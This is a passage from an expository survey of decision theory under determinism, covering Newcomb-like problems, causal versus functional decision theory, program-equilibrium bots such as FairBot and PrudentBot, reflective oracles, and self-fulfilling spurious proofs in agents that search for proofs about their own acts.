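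- If she raises her hand, L can be true only if H is true. To stay 90% confident in L, she must be at least 90% confident in H.
- If she lowers her hand, L can be true only if H is false. To stay 90% confident in L, she must be at least 90% confident that H is false.

She can't do both, and the same conflict arises whenever her confidence in L is above 50%. Elga's main result covers every theory that values an act by averaging over what might be true on the supposition that the agent performs it, including EDT and most versions of CDT. No such theory can always recommend betting on the laws one believes in and also recommend the equivalent of two-boxing when the "prediction" is a fact about the past. Melissa Fusco has replied in defense of CDT by treating the laws as predictors and using the fact that an agent's opinions shift with what she expects to do, as they did in Damascus.

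### Counterfactuals without miracles or a changed past

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, tries to keep both the past and the laws fixed. Gallow uses the same method as for bets on a coin, changing the agent's act and leaving alone whatever the act doesn't influence.

Gallow applies this to two causal models. One contains the agent's act and whether a law is broken, and the other contains her act and the initial conditions of the universe. Her act influences neither the laws nor the initial conditions, so if she had acted differently, no law would have been broken and the initial conditions would have been the same.

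It seems to follow that the laws and the initial conditions would both have stayed the same if she had acted differently, which is impossible. Gallow blocks this step by requiring that the variables in a causal model can take any combination of values. A model containing her act, the laws and the initial conditions would break this rule, because unbroken laws and the actual initial conditions allow only the actual act. No correct model therefore contains all three, and Gallow's theory doesn't determine whether the laws and the initial conditions would both have stayed the same.

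This helps with bets on a past that the agent already knows. In one of Gallow's examples, she is certain that the initial conditions were c:

| | Initial conditions were c | Initial conditions were not c |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $10 | $0 |
| Bet B | $1 | $11 |

She should obviously take bet A. But if acting differently would have meant different initial conditions, CDT recommends B, because B looks better whichever bet she takes. If she takes A and wins $10, she would have won $11 with B. If she takes B and wins $1, she would have won nothing with A. Gallow's theory holds c fixed and compares $10 with $1, so it recommends A. Lewis's account has the same problem with a parallel bet on whether a law will be broken, and Gallow's theory avoids it there too.

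It doesn't help Suzie, however. She doesn't know whether P is true, and P is a claim about the past, so raising her hand is still $9 better on a theory that holds the past fixed.

Schwarz raises eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, and Gallow answers them in the comments. In one, Schwarz asks why the act doesn't influence whether a law is broken, given that, for Lewis, any other act would require a miracle. Gallow answers that even performing the *same* act slightly differently would require one, so whether a miracle occurs doesn't depend on which act is performed. Schwarz then asks what happens if the act is described so precisely that it can be performed in only one way. Gallow replies that other things in the world could still vary, but Schwarz would like an independent reason for letting them vary.

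In another objection, the laws contain a number that could have been different, and a woman considers betting that a well-known past event never happened. A model with suitably chosen variables implies that if she had made the bet, the event would not have happened. Gallow conceded that a simplification in the 2022 paper caused this problem, and said that a stricter condition from an earlier paper prevents it. That condition requires a model to remain correct in the imagined worlds as well as in the actual one. Schwarz finds this strange, since a world with a miracle may have a different causal structure from ours.

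The most important objection for decisions concerns combined bets. In Schwarz's example, a woman should accept a bet that no law is broken and should also accept a bet that the initial conditions were c. Gallow's theory can't evaluate the two bets as a package, because that would require a model of all three variables. Gallow answers that good bets don't always combine into a good bet. It is reasonable to pay 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if a coin doesn't land heads, or for one that pays $1 if it doesn't land tails, but a bet that it will land neither heads nor tails is hopeless. This doesn't quite meet the objection, because the hopeless bet pays only if both claims are true, whereas Schwarz's package pays for each claim separately. It is hard to see how she could be required to accept each bet while it remains an open question whether she should accept both at once.

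### Ignoring what the laws rule out

Another repair is to remove the impossible outcomes before calculating. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, think it may be true that Suzie would win $10 if P is true and she raises her hand. But she is certain that this would break the laws, so it gives her no reason to raise it. Their theory has three steps:

1. For each act, remove the outcomes that she is certain would violate the actual laws.
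2. Adjust her probabilities for that act so that the remaining possibilities add up to 100%.
3. Choose the act with the best expected causal consequences.

In Suzie's table, the first step removes both $10 outcomes, so raising her hand is worth −$1 and lowering it is worth $1. In the usual Newcomb problem, the predictor is reliable but can be wrong, so the first step removes nothing and she should take both boxes. But if she were certain that the predictor had calculated her act correctly from the past and the laws, the same steps would leave $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, and this version of CDT would recommend one-boxing.

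James Joyce and others reply that Suzie doesn't face a real decision. If each state of the world in her table already settles what she does, then she is only finding out which state she is in. Sandgren and Williamson answer with a choice among three acts, in which each possible state rules out just one of them:

| | State 1 (rules out A) | State 2 (rules out B) | State 3 (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
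| Act A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Act B | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Act C | $10 | $10 | $0 |

In every state she can perform two of the three acts, so she has a real choice. But A pays only in the state that rules it out, so choosing A would be absurd however confident she is in that state. Once we remove the impossible outcomes, A is worth nothing and the other two acts are worth $10 each.

Kment combines EDT and CDT. An agent should follow EDT on the assumption that facts she can't affect determine her act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. She then averages the results, using weights that depend on how likely she thinks each assumption is. This gives the intuitive answer for Suzie, but it also means that someone certain of determinism should always follow EDT, which is a large concession for a causalist to make.

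McNamara argues that causal decision theory is right and that people have been using the wrong counterfactuals. What we hold fixed when we imagine a different act depends on which questions matter in the context. When someone is betting on L, whether L is a law is what matters, so she should hold it fixed. Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests either adding impossible worlds to the theory of counterfactuals or rewriting the decision with terms that always refer to the same thing.

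### Two copies of one program

The same conflict can arise in a problem that doesn't explicitly mention the past or the laws. Suppose two computers run exact copies of a deterministic program and receive the same inputs. They play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), and neither can signal the other.

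CDT recommends defecting, because defecting gets 1 more whatever the other copy does. But the copies can't act differently from each other, so the only possible results are 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, and a program that follows CDT gets 1. This holds even if the computers are light years apart, or if one of them ran yesterday and has already stopped.

Some people conclude that each copy can "control" what the other does without causing it. If one copy cooperates, so does the other, so each can bring about either result by choosing. A critic can reply that each copy only knows what the other does, just as a weather forecaster can know that it will rain elsewhere without controlling the rain.

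One answer depends on what is supposed to do the controlling. If two computers in separate rooms run the same procedure on the same inputs, they reach the same decision, though neither controls the other. If anything controls both acts, it is the procedure. An agent can claim that control only if she thinks of herself as the procedure rather than as one of the bodies that carry it out.

### Choosing the output of a procedure

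Yudkowsky and Nate Soares built functional decision theory (FDT) on this idea. For each output her decision procedure could give, an agent supposes that the procedure gives that output wherever it is computed. She then chooses the output with the best consequences. The copies cooperate under FDT, because either both cooperate or neither does. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that runs or works through her procedure gets the same output as she does, so FDT recommends taking one box.

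Unlike EDT, FDT doesn't follow every correlation. In Nozick's example of a son considering an academic career, the gene doesn't compute his decision, so FDT doesn't recommend avoiding that career.

FDT lets Suzie hold the ancient state of the world and the laws fixed while varying what they *imply* about her hand. P is partly a claim about what they imply, so if her procedure had a different output, P would have a different truth value. She should therefore lower her hand. But if we replace P with a long list of ancient states, as Schwarz would prefer, it is much less clear that anything on the list depends on her procedure, so it is unclear what FDT recommends.

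This is an instance of FDT's main problem. A deterministic procedure with a given input has only one output. If the output is "one box", then supposing that it is "both boxes" means supposing a mathematical truth is false. Leong avoided this problem for the hitchhiker by asking what the procedure would do with a different input, but here the input is the same.

Suppose two calculators both show that 7 × 8 is 56. If 7 × 8 were 57, presumably both would show 57, which is the kind of answer FDT relies on. But it's unclear whether 8 × 7 would also be 57, or whether eight boxes of seven eggs would hold 57 eggs. Standard logic doesn't help, because anything follows from a contradiction. We need a rule for which other truths change when we suppose that one is false, and nobody has found a generally accepted one.

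The choice of rule affects what people should do. A predictor might use a rough psychological model of the woman, or a program that gives the same answers as her procedure but works in a completely different way. FDT's advice depends on whether the model or program would have given a different result if her procedure had. A program that reasons about its own output can also be misled by proofs about what it will do.

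### Does the determinism have to be exact?

Ahmed argues that CDT's problem doesn't depend on determinism. Suppose the laws involve chance, and Q is a claim about the distant past. Q is 20% likely to be true if a woman raises her hand and 80% likely if she lowers it.

| | Q is true | Q is false | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She raises her hand | wins $3 | loses $1 | loses $0.20 |
| She lowers her hand | wins $1 | loses $3 | wins $0.20 |

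CDT recommends raising because it pays $2 more in each column, although people who raise lose money on average. But no outcome is impossible now, so a causalist can defend the advice as she would defend two-boxing with a fallible predictor. She may win, and whether she does was settled long before she chose.

Exactness matters more to a theory that removes impossible outcomes. Sandgren and Williamson consider someone who is only 99% confident that the outcomes in question would violate the laws. If removing an outcome requires certainty, every outcome stays in the table, and the recommended act changes. Suppose Suzie's act matches what the past favoured 99% of the time. The theory now recommends raising her hand, even though raising it loses 89 cents on average and lowering it wins 89 cents. They say a tiny loss of confidence could matter this much because it makes an impossible outcome possible.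 They also consider removing outcomes that are only very likely to violate the laws, but any cut-off, such as 99%, looks arbitrary. They don't settle the question.

Kment's average avoids the sudden change because its weight on EDT falls gradually as an agent becomes less sure that facts beyond her influence determine her act.

For EDT, only the strength of the correlation matters. If two players make the same choice with probability m, whichever act one of them chooses, cooperating has an expected value of 2m and defecting has an expected value of m + 3(1 − m). Cooperating is therefore better when m is above 75%.

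FDT's recommendation also depends on the source of the correlation. Suppose two players make the same choice 99% of the time. If they run the same program and the mismatches come from random hardware faults, FDT recommends cooperating. If they run unrelated programs that happen to behave similarly, FDT recommends defecting, because changing one program's output would not change the other's.

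## Can one program predict another that is predicting it?

Two copies of one program reach the same decision without either copy predicting the other. If the programs are different, each may try to predict the other. A standard programming technique lets a program contain a complete description of itself, so two programs can each have the other's source code.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use the game of matching pennies to show the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match, while the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that predict each other correctly. If the first chooses heads, the second will choose tails, so the first should have chosen tails, and so on. No pair of definite choices is consistent with both predictions being right.

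### Simulations that never finish

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it:

```
def First():   return run(Second)
def Second():  return opposite(run(First))
```

The computer can't finish running First until it finishes running Second, which requires finishing another run of First, so neither program ever returns an answer. The same thing happens if Second is also written to match. "Both heads" and "both tails" would then be self-consistent predictions, but simulation would never find either one.

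A cleverer predictor might avoid simulation, but it still can't be right about every program. Suppose predict(X) always finishes and returns the output, 0 or 1, of any program X that finishes. Someone could then write:

```
def D():
    return 1 - predict(D)
```

If a program D runs another program, predict, to predict whether D will return 0 or 1, and then returns the opposite, predict is wrong about D. Turing used this "diagonal" argument for the halting problem, and Gijsbers applied it to the paradox of predictability.

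The same problem recurs with a more powerful predictor. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A machine with this oracle could predict ordinary programs, but not every other machine with the same oracle.

### Giving the predictor more time

The diagonal argument requires D to run the predictor to the end and then reverse its answer. A time limit can prevent this. Suppose every agent has N steps in which to choose 0 or 1, and the rules count any agent that hasn't finished by then as choosing 0. The predictor has no such limit:

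```
def predict(X):
    run X for N steps
    return X's answer, or 0 if X has not finished
```

Running D for N steps takes the predictor more than N steps. If D tries to run the predictor on D, it runs out of time before it gets an answer, so it chooses 0, as predicted. The predictor is right about every agent that obeys the limit, including agents written to do the opposite of what it predicts.

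This solution lets only one of the programs predict the other, because they can't each have more time than the other. It also works only while the forecast stays hidden.

### Proving what the other program will do

A program can sometimes find out what another will do without running it, by proving a statement about its code. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study programs that use this method. Earlier researchers had written a program, now known as CliqueBot, that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. But it defects against a program that does the same thing and differs by a single character. FairBot is more flexible:

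```
def FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FairBot) = cooperate:
        return cooperate
    return defect
```

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the proof system proves only true statements. The outcome between two FairBots is less obvious, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, settles the question. If a suitable proof system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Here, S is "both FairBots cooperate".

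1. If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each FairBot will then cooperate, so S is true.
3. The proof system can establish steps 1 and 2 from the programs' code, so it can prove "if S is provable, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

The result still holds if the programs search only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is large enough. It also holds if the programs are written in different languages. Barasz and colleagues credit the proof to Vladimir Slepnev.

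FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it would earn more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

#### Which consistent outcome do the programs reach?

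*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DupocBot into CupodBot. Neither program's code refers to the payoffs, and the proof system's rules are the same for both words, so the swap also turns every proof into another proof of the same length. Two DupocBots with a large enough limit cooperate, so two CupodBots with the same limit must defect. This is surprising because CupodBot cooperates by default. Both pairs reach the outcome they search for a proof of, even though the other outcome also seemed consistent.

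The swap also settles what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which had been an open problem. Each program's search is the mirror image of the other's, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate because it had proved that CupodBot cooperates, but CupodBot would defect, making the proved statement false. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked the result in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

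Neither program predicts the other in this game, although we can predict both. Their proof system could also prove the outcome, but only with proofs longer than the programs' length limit.

This kind of cooperation depends on how much of the other program each one can read. Duclaux and colleagues also consider players who can change what their programs do without changing what their opponents observe. If both players can do this, reading the other's program creates no new stable outcomes in which each player picks one definite program, and both defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

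### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Fallenstein and colleagues propose a different solution, in which programs can consult a "reflective oracle". A program asks it whether the probability that some program M returns 1 is greater than p. M may consult the same oracle, and it may ask about itself. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
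- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

A program can try to defy the oracle by asking about itself:

```
def M():
    if oracle(M, 0.5) = yes:  return 0
    return 1
```

The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, because M would never return 1, or if it always answered no, because M would always return 1. But if it answers yes half the time, M returns 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow either answer. Although M still does the opposite of what each answer suggests, each answer is correct because the question was about the probability that M returns 1, not what M would do this time. Deutsch's model of a loop that flips a bit has the same solution.

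Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can follow these rules for every program of this kind at once. Programs can use it to choose acts by CDT, treating other players as an ordinary part of the world. When such programs play each other, they play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, each chooses heads half the time.

Programs that use the oracle still defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. In games with several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the programs play. They can predict each other's probabilities because they all use the same oracle.

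It is hard to see where such an oracle would come from. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate their answers better and better if it runs for long enough. But the paper says the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the approach as excellent and perhaps underappreciated, but objects that its agents still have unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the idea to agents that learn to predict themselves. Such an agent must include its own behaviour among the possibilities it considers, and the paper shows that reflective oracles, or a new variant of them, can ensure this.

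### Can an agent know too much about its predictor?

More computing power can make an agent worse off. Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the predictor understands the agent's decision procedure but can't run it in full. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor.

Before choosing, the agent works out whether the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. It then treats the contents as settled, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without knowing the details of the calculation, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to calculate the prediction might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

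*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal versions, which use Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for whole numbers) and ZFC (a stronger set that can prove Peano arithmetic sound). In both versions, the agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first act it finds such a proof for.

| Predictor's search | Agent's search | Result |
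|---|---|---|
| All proofs in Peano arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to a length limit | One box, $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to a length limit | All proofs in Peano arithmetic | Both boxes, $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent can prove that the predictor will forecast one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes. It can't prove that any act leads to $1,001,000, but it can prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it one-boxes.

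In the second row, the agent can find out what the predictor did, but it can't prove from its weaker axioms that the predictor is reliable. It would prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000 if the box were full and $1,000 if it were empty. The agent takes both either way, and the predictor can prove this.

One commenter suggested that two-boxing might be right in the second case, because the agent has no proof that the predictor's axioms are consistent. This is a fair defence of the agent's choice, but its reasoning still worried the commenter, because the agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing and fails to prove that it would yield a million.

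A simpler game shows that the problem also arises without proofs. Two players each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an example in which a human plays a program that can simulate her perfectly. She writes 9, confident that the program will predict this and write 1, so she gets $9 and the program gets $1.

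The human needs to know only that the program can predict her and will make the best reply. She would do equally well against an ordinary opponent if she could write down 9, show it to him and leave the room. She has the advantage because the program treats her choice as fixed, so its better prediction puts it at a disadvantage.

### Choosing a policy before calculating the prediction

One remedy is for the agent to commit itself before it knows the prediction. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposes an agent that works in this order:

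```
think briefly
choose a policy for using anything learned later
think for longer
follow the policy
```

The agent relies on a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. When the agent chooses its policy, it doesn't yet know what the predictor will forecast, but it can expect the forecast to depend on the policy. If the predictor has enough time to simulate this early stage, the best policy is to take one box whatever the later calculation shows.

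The best policy also depends on how the predictor uses its forecast. If it fills the box whenever the chance of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent should take one box just over 95% of the time. This earns an average of about $1,000,050, because the agent collects the extra $1,000 nearly 5% of the time. If the amount in the box is proportional to the chance of one-boxing, the agent should always take one box.

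Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick" because it depends on when the agent chooses its policy. If the agent chooses too early, its beliefs may be too poor to pick a sensible policy, but if it waits too long, it will already know the prediction. Demski gives no general rule for finding a time in between.

The method may also fail when both players use it. In the number game, each player wants to commit to 9 before the other does. If both commit without looking, both get nothing. Choosing early helps against an opponent who waits and responds, but it doesn't help two early choosers coordinate.

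### Proofs that make themselves true

A program that looks for proofs about its own acts can choose badly even when nobody is predicting it. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, discusses an agent that gets $5 for one act and $10 for another, so it should take the $10. For each act, the agent looks for a proof of the form "if I do this, I get that amount", and then takes the act with the larger amount.

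In ordinary logic, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10. Let S be "I take the $5".

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the agent can also prove that it doesn't take the $10.
2. It follows that "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is provable.
3. If the agent finds that proof before it finds the correct one, it compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. If the agent knows its own search order well enough to prove this, Löb's theorem implies that S is provable.

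The agent takes the $5, and every statement it has proved is true. Its assumption about its own behaviour is correct only because the agent acts on it. FairBots cooperate through the same kind of reasoning, but here it leads to the worse outcome.

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* shows how this could happen by accident. If the program that pays the $10 must first do a long calculation, the correct proof that $10 is available has to include that calculation, but the misleading proof can leave it out. An agent that checks shorter proofs first may therefore find the misleading one before the correct one.

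Vladimir Nesov suggested a fix known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for any proof that it won't perform a particular act. If it finds one, it immediately performs that act:

```
for each act a:
    if there is a proof that I don't do a:
        do a
```

This rule makes the agent counterpredictive towards proofs about itself. If its proof system proves only true statements, it will never find a proof that it won't do something, so the misleading argument can't start. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for a simple class of agents that know their search order, only a search of this kind guarantees the best act. But the agent has to deliberately limit what it can know about itself, and it might remove the rule if it could rewrite itself. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

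Demski's policy-selecting agent avoids the original mistake by occasionally acting at random, so it eventually learns that the $10 is there. But this experimenting causes a new problem in a scenario called Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment, but not if the agent crosses because it thinks crossing is best. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion. Demski only sketches the proof, but concludes that the agent will eventually stop crossing, although it could have crossed safely by choosing to.

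### What does a predictor know about a coin toss?

A definition of a predictor also has to cover agents who randomise. *How to formalize predictors* compares three things a predictor might learn about an agent who tosses a coin: the probability of each choice, a random sample drawn with the same probabilities, or the choice the agent will actually make.

Suppose a woman takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem with probability t. Her expected payoffs are:

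| What the predictor learns | When it fills the box | Expected payoff | Best t |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability t | Unless t is exactly 1 | $1,000,000 + $1,000t if t is below 1, or $1,000 if t is 1 | none |
| An independent sample | If the sample is "one box" | $1,000,000(1 − t) + $1,000t | 0 |
| Her actual choice | If she will take one box | $1,000,000(1 − t) + $1,000t | 0 |

In the first row, she does better by taking both boxes 99% of the time than 90%, and better still at 99.9%. But if she always takes both, she loses the million. For any probability below 1, a slightly higher one is better, so she has no best strategy. One commenter replied that a decision theory could rank her options and accept that none is best.

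*How to formalize predictors* favours sampling because the predictor then doesn't need to know the probability with infinite precision or foresee every coin the woman might toss. An extra decision by the woman can also replace the predictor, provided she makes it without knowing whether it will fill the box or count as her real choice.

A predictor can estimate the probability by taking many samples. Suppose it takes 1,000 and leaves the box empty only if every one is "both boxes". The woman's best strategy is then to take both boxes about 98.6% of the time. The box is almost certain to be full, and she earns about $1,000,985 on average. Using many samples instead of exact knowledge of t removes the sudden drop at t = 1.

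Infra-Bayesianism also describes the predictor through its effects. It is a theory of learning for agents who can't describe their environment with a single probability distribution. In *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, a "law" assigns to each policy a set of ways events might unfold, so the agent's policy can affect what happens even before the agent acts. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies this approach to agents who meet the same Newcomb-like problem repeatedly and can learn from it.

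Sampling and foreseeing the actual choice give the same average payoffs in Newcomb's problem, but only foreseeing is perfect prediction. If the woman tosses a fair coin, an independent sample will differ from her choice half the time.
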